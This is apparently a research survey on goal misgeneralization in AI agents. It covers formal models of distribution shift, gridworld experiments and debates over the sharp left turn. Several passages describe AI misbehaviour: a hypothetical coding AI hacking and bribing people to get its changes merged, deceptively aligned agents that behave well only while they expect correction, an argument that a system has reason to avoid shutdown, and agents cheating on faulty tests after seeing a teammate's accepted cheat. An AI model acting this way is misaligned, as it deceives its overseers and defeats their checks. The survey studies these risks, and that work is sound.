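A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data this model brings about, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

Their coin example separates the two. A feature x is +1 or −1, and the predictor gives heads a probability of ½ + θx. The coin's actual probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, so a predictor with a larger θ makes the coin more biased. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the results for x = 1 are:

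| Predictor | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect, θ = μ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable predictor gives the correct probability. The optimal predictor overstates the coin's bias, but it has a lower error because overstating the bias makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

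Repeated retraining finds the stable predictor. Starting from θ = 0, it gives 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let G(θ) be the result of retraining on D(θ), and let ε be the most that the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in θ. The loss function has two constants: γ is a lower limit on how strongly it curves upwards in θ, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes with θ or with the data. Then

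‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and the process converges to a single stable model. Otherwise it may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining makes the model alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same convergence condition but points out that decision-makers often can't sample the whole distribution they have caused, as when a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A stable model can also be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that its distance from the optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the bound is weak when ε is large. *Outside the Echo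 Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions under which designers can minimize performative risk directly.

The theory of performative prediction carries over to agents fairly easily. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the function a network computes rather than its parameters, so two networks with the same behaviour cause the same shift. Replacing that function with a policy gives the state-visitation distribution. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to θ. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses this formulation and adds the option of deploying no model, which the original framework lacks.

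The theory's main limitation for goal misgeneralization is that it has only one loss function, and so only one goal. It does show how a mistaken policy can persist. A mouse that wrongly expects room B to be empty never goes there, so it never learns otherwise, and retraining on its own experience changes nothing.

### Incentives to change the data

The optimal coin predictor scored well partly by changing the coin. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning algorithms learn such strategies. They call a shift auto-induced if the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. Snow on the roads is an ordinary shift for a crash predictor trained in summer. A collision alarm causes a desirable auto-induced shift when it helps drivers avoid crashes.

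A news recommender can cause two types of shift. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes the mix of users, P(x). They may also change what a given reader wants to read, P(y | x). Both shifts could make clicks easier to predict, which could give the recommender an incentive to cause them. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

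They tested this on a prediction task with two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other constant at the next step, so it becomes easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not use this to make their task easier. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It often produced learners that did make their task easier, especially with large populations.

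Their other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The agents were meant to maximize only the current round's reward, and so to defect, but under population-based training they often cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any population. Krueger and colleagues explain that the Q-learning agent usually repeats its last move, so its estimates give extra weight to the rewards for repeated cooperation (0) and repeated defection (−0.5).

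In a simulated news service, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own influence, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but not in the news service.

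Krueger and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the objective, because changing the readers does raise the accuracy that the designers asked for. It is therefore closely related to goal misgeneralization but not an example of it. The 60% threshold is still relevant because it shows an unwanted strategy appearing only once the learner is good enough to use it.

### Monsters and trees

Two experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* come closer, because their rewards are correct. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect mainly shields while there are monsters and mainly apples once the monsters are gone.

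Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to similar behaviour in training. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

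The grid, rules and starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The researchers only let the agent run for longer, and the shift arose because it was good at destroying monsters. Every agent had eaten some apples in training and had never received a reward for a shield, so its experience contained evidence about the intended goal. The misgeneralization was also partial, since the agents trained on 25 steps still ate apples, but too few.

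Tree Gridworld has no separate test. An agent learns continuously on a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 for each tree it chops down. While there are fewer than ten trees, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

the larger of 0.000001 and 0.3 · ln(1 + n)/ln(11),

where n is the number still standing. With nine trees left, this chance is about 29%. With one left it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. The agent therefore does best in the long run by sparing trees when they are scarce.

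At first, the agent acts randomly and rarely chops anything, so any improvement in its chopping increases its reward. It then gets good enough to clear most of its grids, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when only one to three remain, and later to chop mainly when there are seven or more. When the researchers set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

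In terms of performative prediction, the distribution map here is extremely sensitive to the policy. Chopping the last tree reduces the chance of a new one by a factor of about 87,000, so a small change in policy can greatly change later data. Convergence theorems that require low sensitivity would not apply.

Shah and colleagues suggest that just before the collapse the agent had a misgeneralized goal, chopping as fast as possible, when the intended goal was to chop sustainably. Past experience fitted both. This reading is less convincing than the one for Monster Gridworld. The agent had no experience of how slowly trees return to an empty grid, so it may have been pursuing the right reward with a poor understanding of the environment. Their definition also requires that a little tuning would make the agent do the intended task, and this agent took a long time to learn it. (The delay is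 weak evidence, though, since a grid without trees offers almost nothing to learn from.)

### A growing set of policies

In both gridworlds, competence changed the states the agent met. Competence can also change behaviour directly, by letting an agent carry out plans that used to be too difficult. To model this, let Π_k be the set of policies that an agent with capability k can find and carry out. More capability adds policies and removes none:

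Π₁ ⊆ Π₂ ⊆ Π₃ ⊆ …

The distribution of levels stays fixed. An agent that has learned the goal R′ follows π_k, the policy in Π_k with the highest expected return on R′. As k grows, the return on R′ can't fall, because the old policy is still available, but the return on R can.

Suppose the designers correctly reward a mouse for reaching the cheese (R), but the mouse has learned to seek the strongest smell of cheese (R′). A door on the way to the cheese jams in 20% of attempts, so walking to the cheese earns an average of 0.8 on both R and R′. No policy does better on R. Every level also contains a closed jar of cheese scent that smells as strong as any cheese once opened. Opening the jar takes five particular moves in a row and earns 1 on R′ and 0 on R.

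| Steps the mouse can plan ahead | What it does | Return on R′ | Return on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Walks to the cheese | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Walks to the cheese | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Opens the jar | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A mouse that plans three or four steps ahead gets the best possible score on the intended goal. The designers cannot tell from these scores that planning a fifth step would cause problems.

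The three-step mouse is unlikely to find the jar by accident. If it makes a random move 5% of the time and chooses among four directions, its chance of making the five moves at random in a given attempt is (0.05/4)⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion. But if the designers kept training the mouse after it could plan five steps, it would open the jar, get no reward, and could learn to stop. The failure therefore occurs when capability grows after training, for example if the designers give the mouse more time to plan once it is in use. It can also occur during training, until the feedback corrects the goal.

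Shah and colleagues imagine a larger case with the same structure. A company trains an AI to write software changes, and human programmers compare its work and accept the good changes by clicking "merge". The AI learns the goal of getting people to click. Writing useful code is the best way to do this until the AI understands its own situation and can hack well enough to steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues expect the details to be wrong, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

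### Can the other models absorb capability?

Some gains in capability fit into the earlier models. A level specifies what each action does, so a new tool changes the level. If the mouse gets a can opener, the designers can describe this as moving from levels where "use the opener" does nothing to levels where it opens the jar. The usual results about changes in the mix of levels then apply if the training family includes levels with working openers.

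Better planning doesn't count as a distribution shift in the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because it changes the policy and leaves every level as it was. All the jar levels are distinguishing from the start, since the best policy for R′ is to open the jar and this does badly on R. The share of distinguishing levels is therefore 100% both before and after the mouse improves.

Their guarantee for regret-based training doesn't help here either, because it covers only a fixed policy. The three-step mouse has a regret of 0, the lowest possible, in every jar level, so the theorem correctly implies that its policy will do well on any mix of them. But when the mouse plans further ahead, it keeps its goal and adopts a different policy, with a regret of 0.8.

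A causal model can include planning depth as a variable that influences the mouse's moves, and an intervention can raise it from three to five. To predict the effect, the modeller has to say which policy the mouse would choose at each depth. That requires R′ and the sets Π_k, which the causal graph can include but doesn't supply. A modeller could also treat the mouse's planning program as part of the environment and only its goal as the agent. Depth would then be a property of the level, but this works only for agents whose planning and goals are in separate parts.

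Designers can still use levels to look for the problem in advance. If some training levels had jars that open in two moves, a three-step mouse with the wrong goal would open them and earn nothing. Making a shortcut easier can substitute for making the agent more capable. But designers have to think of the jar, or build an adversary whose edits can make jars easier to open.

### Better predictions in the service of a wrong goal

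Ngo and colleagues warn that better prediction, which is part of better planning, can worsen goal misgeneralization in an agent with a biased reward model. Their example of an agent that plans with learned models is PlaNet. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead with a transition model, scores the results with a reward model and refines the best sequences.

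The jar shows how little improvement this can take. Suppose the reward model scores smell, and the transition model is right about each of the five moves with probability p, independently. One mistake ruins the attempt and earns 0 on both goals. Opening the jar then has an expected return of p⁵ on R′, while the familiar walk to the cheese still has 0.8. If the mouse estimates its own reliability correctly, it switches to the jar when

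p⁵ > 0.8, or p > 0.956.

When the accuracy of single predictions is p = 0.95, the jar is worth 0.77, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Raising p to 0.96, with no other change, makes the jar worth 0.82, so the mouse opens the jar and its return on the intended goal drops from 0.8 to 0.

The calculation assumes that the agent has a separate planner. Ngo and colleagues describe it as an open question how far networks without a separate planner implicitly plan towards goals of their own. The larger model with sets of policies doesn't need this assumption, because it only concerns which policies an agent can carry out. But it is harder to apply, because nobody has a list of the policies in Π_k for a real network.

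### When a means becomes an end

A small error in a goal might seem likely to cause only a small loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that it can cause the largest loss possible. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state has a reward of 0. Moving leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise has no effect.
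- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. Moving leads to the terminal goal, and staying keeps the agent where it is.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy is always to move. With M = 200 and ε = 0.01, it spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, and its average reward is about 1.95 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

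The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but valuable because of what follows. Let V be the value of each state, meaning the total reward above the average that an agent can expect after starting there. Setting V to 0 in the common state, it is about 195 at the instrumental goal and 198 at the terminal goal. A proxy reward conflates reward with value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

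(1 − β) · R + β · V.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, M can be made large enough and ε small enough that every policy that is best for the proxy has a true average reward of −1. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.015 is enough. The proxy then gives the instrumental goal a reward of nearly 2, which an agent can collect at every step by staying there, while it can visit the terminal goal only about once in a hundred steps.

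The proof can be read geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a state-visitation distribution, and the possible distributions form a triangle. Its corners correspond to staying in the common state, always moving, and staying at the instrumental goal. Average reward is a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each state, so maximizing it means going as far as possible across the triangle in one direction, which generally leads to a corner. Because the terminal goal is so hard to revisit, the triangle is very flat, and a slight change in direction can change which corner is furthest.

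This also fits the model of growing policy sets. Suppose an agent knows that it can stay in the common state or keep moving, but hasn't discovered that it can also stay at the instrumental goal. It picks the correct policy even with the conflated reward. When it discovers the third option, it switches from the best policy to the worst, although the environment and the agent's goal haven't changed.

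Strictly, the theorem covers a wrong reward, not a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. Marklund and colleagues trace the error to training on human choices. Someone choosing between two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but a common method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. If the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns V, up to a constant. But the mathematics depends only on what the agent maximizes, so it also applies to a proxy goal that arose under a correct reward. For example, the agent in Keys and Chests that collected useless keys behaved much like one that treated a means as an end.

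The theorem covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. They leave a general theorem for later work. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

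### Do capabilities generalize further than goals?

The jar example depends on both a wrong goal and a gain in skill. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that powerful AI systems will have both by default. Soares expects that some system will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that the properties that made it seem safe will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

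Soares's main reason is that systems are pulled more strongly towards accurate reasoning than towards the objective their designers prefer. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, so systems that start in different places tend to converge on similar skills, which he compares to falling into a well. But those skills don't determine what the system uses them for. He adds that better reasoning may undermine safety training, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

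Soares supports this with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people evolved hunger and sexual desire, not an explicit wish to spread their genes. When they became clever enough to invent contraception, they used it to have sex without having children.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) breaks the argument into claims that readers can assess separately: capabilities generalize to many domains, they do so suddenly and in all of those domains at once, existing alignment techniques then stop working, and people fail to intervene.

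Parts of this can be stated mathematically. The question of what the skills will be used for corresponds to the choice of R′ in the model of growing policy sets. Richens and Everitt support the same point more rigorously by showing that one causal model is enough to plan for any utility defined on its variables. The jar example shows that a guarantee for a weaker agent's policy can stop holding when the agent improves, and that behaviour can change suddenly while capability improves smoothly. The remaining claims are forecasts. These models don't imply that skills will improve in every domain at once, that training only weakly influences goals, or that people will fail to respond.

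Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects specifically to the evolutionary argument. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, or about every 20 years, while a human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion learning updates in that time. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived, culture would have accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. He concludes that human abilities jumped because so much learning had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run, so he sees no comparable untapped source of improvement.

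Pope also denies that contraception is an example of misgeneralization. In his view, goal misgeneralization requires one trained system that behaves differently in new conditions. People in the ancestral and modern environments each learn from their own surroundings from birth, so he likens them to two separate training runs on different data.

This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence, but it doesn't affect the jar example, which doesn't depend on evolution. Pope also argues that alignment techniques usually keep working as capabilities advance. He lists eight techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances, such as better ways of choosing a model's size, and expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He proposes testing this directly. He makes an exception for techniques that rely on a network's internal structure, and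 he is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since this could gradually move them away from human values.

Most of the advances on Pope's list come before or during training, so developers can apply their alignment techniques again to the improved model. In the maze, they would train the mouse again once it can plan five steps. It would then open the jar and earn nothing, and this correct feedback could change its goal. Soares's scenario is more worrying for a system that extends its own abilities while in use, such as by inventing tools or working out new methods, because it then faces choices for which nobody has rewarded or corrected it.

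One reason to expect goals to generalize well is that it is often easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Someone who couldn't design a bridge can still want it to stay up. An AI could likewise learn a preference from people and apply it to plans that none of them could have produced. This requires R′ to rank the new policies in Π_{k+1} roughly as R would. Comparing only the policies in Π_k during training can't establish this, since the smell-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse behave identically until one of them can open the jar.

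## Small shifts that the agent can recognize

A mouse that learns to plan further ahead can change its behaviour in an unaltered maze, and if it can tell two kinds of situation apart, a tiny alteration may be enough to change what it does. This conflicts with the common expectation that a model may do badly when test data differ greatly from training data but should do well when the two are close. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) traces that expectation to classical machine learning theory.

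### A thousand bits

Suppose a maze level consists of 1,000 bits. The first bit records whether a lamp above the maze is on, and the other 999 describe the maze. The lamp has nothing to do with the cheese, and its bit is always 0 in training.

Later, someone switches the lamp on in every level. This changes 0.1% of the input, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the probability that the lamp is on rises from 0 to 1.

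Now suppose the lamp stays off and each of the other bits flips with probability 5%, which changes about 50 bits per level. If those bits were independent fair coin flips in training, they still are after the noise, so the total variation distance is 0. Suppose instead that they record 333 facts about the maze, three times each. The three copies of each fact always agreed in training, but after the noise there is almost no chance that they agree for all 333 facts, so the distance is almost 1. A mouse that goes by the majority of the copies still gets any one fact right 99.3% of the time.

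| Shift | Share of bits changed | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp goes on | 0.1% | 1 |
| Random flips, independent bits | about 5% | 0 |
| Random flips, each fact recorded three times | about 5% | almost 1 |

Whether a mouse's behaviour changes depends on how it responds to the lamp, which neither column shows. If it ignores the lamp, it does exactly what it did in training, but if it goes to the cheese when the lamp is off and to the corner when the lamp is on, its target changes in every level.

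If returns lie between 0 and 1, a fixed policy's average return can't change by more than the total variation distance. If the lamp were on in only one later level in a thousand, the distance would be 0.001, and no mouse's average return could fall by more than that. In the original maze, the corner policy's return fell by the full distance, 0.89. When the distance is 1, the bound allows any change in average return.

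Researchers often measure shift by comparing the features a trained network computes from its inputs, hoping these capture what matters. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested this approach on an image classifier and many corrupted versions of its test set. By one common measure, two versions were almost equally far from the training data (223.36 and 224.04), but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. A second measure did no better. Xie, Wei and colleagues point out that a shift may leave predictions unchanged if the classifier is insensitive to the features that shifted.

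Xie and colleagues propose measuring how far apart a network's features are for the classes it predicts. This distance tracked accuracy closely on corrupted images, so it seems a good test for lost competence. It probably wouldn't expose a wrong goal, because a mouse that heads confidently for the corner could also have well-separated features.

### Policies that depend on a cue

The lamp mouse follows one policy in the dark and another in the light. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 conference paper, formalizes how training can select policies like this, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the mathematics in full. They describe a model as a mixture

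π(y | x) = w₁ · π₁(y | x) + … + w_N · π_N(y | x),

where x is the input, y is the output, each π_i is a complete policy that may act differently on different inputs, and the weights w_i add up to 1. Training leaves the component policies alone and changes only their weights. Each policy has a score η_i, its weight is proportional to e^(η_i), and training raises the average reward by changing each score at the rate

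w_i · (r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the policy's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture.

They prove that, under this process, the weight of any policy that earns less than the best one goes to zero. They also prove that if two policies are tied for best, the one that started with more weight keeps increasing its lead, because each policy's weight changes at a rate that depends on its current value.

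To see what this means in the maze, suppose the designers have learned their lesson about corners and put the cheese elsewhere in 90% of training levels. The lamp is still always off. The mouse starts as a mixture of three policies:

| Policy | Return on R, lamp off | Return on R, lamp on | Weight at the start | Weight partway through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 24.4% |
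| Cheese if lamp off, corner if on | 1.00 | 0.10 | 60% | 73.3% |
| Always corner | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 2.3% |

Training removes the corner policy, as the designers hoped. But it also reduces the weight on the cheese policy, which has earned full reward throughout.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this goes when several policies are tied, but in their equations it continues until only one policy is left. The changes in the scores always add up to zero, so as the corner policy's score falls without limit, another score has to rise without limit. Because the difference between e^(−η) for the two tied policies stays constant, only the heavier one's score can rise this way. The mouse therefore ends up following the lamp policy alone, though the last part of the change is very slow.

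The calculation never includes returns from levels with the lamp on. The distinguishing levels here are those where the lamp is on and the cheese is away from the corner. The lamp policy does badly only on these levels, and training includes none of them, no matter how often the designers move the cheese.

### A model that refuses half the questions

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They put a label, A or B, in front of multiple-choice questions and trained a model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After training, the model acted as each character about half the time.

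Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on B instead produced the same pattern with A and B swapped. Since the questions were the same under both labels, lack of knowledge can't explain the model's failure on B.

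A variant of the experiment is closer to goal misgeneralization, since refusing isn't much of a goal. Instead of refusing, each character gave the letter after the correct one, which takes as much knowledge as answering correctly. As before, training on A raised accuracy on A, to 65%, and lowered accuracy on B, to 15%.

The cue doesn't have to be an artificial label. In a version without labels, the characters differed in which of two collections of questions they would answer, and training on one collection reduced accuracy on the other from 36.5% to zero. In another version the cue was a year, and each policy answered questions up to its own cutoff and refused later ones. Training on questions marked 2025, and then on questions marked 2026, fixed performance on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

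These results show that correct rewards can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training produces such policies, because the researchers acknowledge that they introduced the failing policies themselves. Che and Wu (2026) report in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning itself taught a policy to respond to a cue, a visible display of its own payoff such as a score or a balance. The policy kept chasing this display in new domains and did worse on the real task as a result.

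### Does the shift create the wrong goal?

Two kinds of mice could behave like the lamp mouse. The first has a goal that depends on the lamp, with a reward function that rewards reaching the cheese in the dark and the corner in the light. The second always wants the corner, but goes to the cheese in the dark because it expects its trainers to change it if it doesn't. Researchers call the second kind of agent deceptively aligned.

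According to an argument older than these experiments, a deceptively aligned agent has the wrong goal throughout training, and the shift only reveals it. Designers could try to correct the goal or to remove every difference between training and use that the agent might recognize. Removing all these differences looks hopeless for most purposes, because people want AI systems for problems that didn't come up in training, and even running a system for longer than in training is a difference.

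This also makes a small distance between distributions less reassuring. An ordinary agent can cope with a small shift if little that matters to its task changes, but a deceptively aligned agent might act on a slight difference that is irrelevant to the task.

The argument assumes an agent that cares about what happens after training and understands that training could change it. Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their own demonstration requires no planning or intention. Watching the mouse with the lamp on and off isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the mouse would behave the same way under either one.

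Part of the argument applies to any network that has stopped learning. By the end of training, the corner mouse's response to every possible level was fixed, including levels nobody had built yet, so moving the cheese didn't change those responses. Whether they amount to a goal depends on how consistently the mouse heads for the corner across many levels.

### Asking for help

If an agent could notice that its situation is unfamiliar, it could stop and ask for help before doing damage. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this with the CoinRun agent that runs past misplaced coins. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with coins in random places and let the first agent request moves from it.

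Some of the methods tested had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which move to make. This improved results, but the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Other methods had it ask when an observation was unusual, judged from either the raw image or the network's internal features, and these did somewhat better. Asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and did about as well as those based on unusual observations.

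To find out what the detectors were missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the test levels to decide when to hand control to the expert. Both did far better than any earlier method. The program that received raw images handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal features did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second program had learned to hand over control near ledges, where many of the coins were, probably because the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

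Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a new kind of input can look entirely familiar in the features a network has learned, because training doesn't push the network to learn features that don't help with its task. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the classifier's features scored 0.537 at recognizing the dogs as new, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on uncertainty measure whether the network is unsure which familiar label to use, so they can miss cases where it is confidently wrong, as the corner mouse is when it heads for the corner.

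A detector that uses raw inputs would flag the lamp immediately, because the lamp was never on in training, but it would also flag irrelevant changes such as blue paint on the walls. Li and colleagues found that choosing the features that best reveal one set of new images made a detector worse at spotting other sets. So whoever builds the detector needs some idea of which changes matter, and this is usually unknown in goal misgeneralization.

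The lamp mouse's failure should be easier to detect from internal features than the CoinRun agent's. The mouse reacts to the lamp even though it shouldn't matter, so its features must carry some trace of the lamp. Detection may be harder for the CoinRun agent because it fails by ignoring a relevant change, which its features might not register.

In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, even badly timed help was better than none. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for the wider problem, in which an agent never meets an expert in training and must decide when to hand over control in a changed environment.

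### One line in a shared record

Current language models can respond strongly to small cues that no experimenter deliberately trained them to respond to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Many agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

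Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. For another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another experiment, cheating by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

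This has much in common with goal misgeneralization. The agents that cheated were competent, since they also wrote working code of their own. Their behaviour fits the goal of getting a program accepted and conflicts with the goal in the instructions. They could also have avoided cheating, since the same models seldom cheated when they worked alone.

But the models weren't being trained while they worked alone. Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training, and Vaid tested released models without examining how their developers had trained them. If developers had rewarded programs simply for passing tests, the cheating would result from a wrong reward.

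It's also unclear whether the record changes what the agents pursue or what they believe. Vaid offers two explanations. The agent may take an accepted cheat as permission. If it has always tried to do what its operators approve of, it might now be wrong about what that is, which would make it more like the mouse with outdated odds about the cheese than like the corner mouse. Or the agent may have been willing to cheat all along and only learned how from the record, like the smell-seeking mouse that changed course once it could open the jar.

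There is evidence for both. When told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team that had an empty record and wasn't told this. That supports permission. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

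The experiments therefore show that these models' policies depend on a cue, which can be as small as one line. Calling this goal misgeneralization would require evidence about the models' training that the experiments don't provide.

### When distance does predict the outcome

Distance is a better guide when the shifts resemble one another. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) compared several measures of how far new image collections were from the training data. The Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions, correlated best with the drop in classifier performance. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that most methods, once calibrated on some artificial changes to images, reliably predicted accuracy under others. Both results concern lost accuracy, though, and neither involves an agent with a competing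 goal.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is closer to the subject because it concerns how AI systems choose to behave. The experiment used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's earlier o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations, another on the same number about systems that misbehave, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

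The tests used tasks that were progressively less like the documents. On the multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on, the model that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about misbehaviour did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety. In realistic conversations, these two models mostly scored about the same. When all three models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

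So the influence of the documents faded with distance. This is good evidence that what a model learns about how to behave can be local to situations like those in training, at least for this model and this collection of documents. However, people ranked the tasks by judging how similar they are, not by using a formula like total variation. In such a ranking, a maze with the lamp on would be very close to the training levels.

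Even in this experiment, distance didn't predict every result. In conversations, both models that had read the documents did at least as well as the model that had read none, and the model that had read about misbehaviour did best on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that reading about misbehaviour may have made such failures more salient to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more efficiently in later training.

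## Which goal is learned, a question no model of the shift answers

The three models in OpenAI's experiment differed only in the documents they were trained on before the final stage of training, yet they behaved differently on the tests closest to those documents. A description of the change from final training to testing would have been the same for all three.

### The argument

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in every training level. What the mouse sees, what it does and what reward it gets are then the same under R and R′, and the training program has nothing else to work from. If P(R) is the probability that R is the goal behind the rewards, then

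P(R | data) / P(R′ | data) = [P(R) / P(R′)] · [P(data | R) / P(data | R′)].

The last ratio is 1, and it stays 1 after a million more levels of the same kind. The data therefore leave the odds where they were. (The lemma of Friedl and colleagues on indifferent training rests on the same ambiguity.)

A network still settles on some behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues proved for mixtures of policies that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its advantage over the other. Training can therefore turn a slight initial tendency into a fixed behaviour without any evidence in favour of it.

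Models of the shift describe the situations before and after it, whether by a distance between distributions, a replaced mechanism or a share of distinguishing levels. In the maze, designers can learn from such a description that the goals conflict in 90% of later levels. But the same training levels can produce a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that seeks the corner, and both can face the same later levels, so anything calculated from the levels alone is the same for both mice.

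A prediction therefore needs a second model, one that describes the learner: its inductive bias and its training history.

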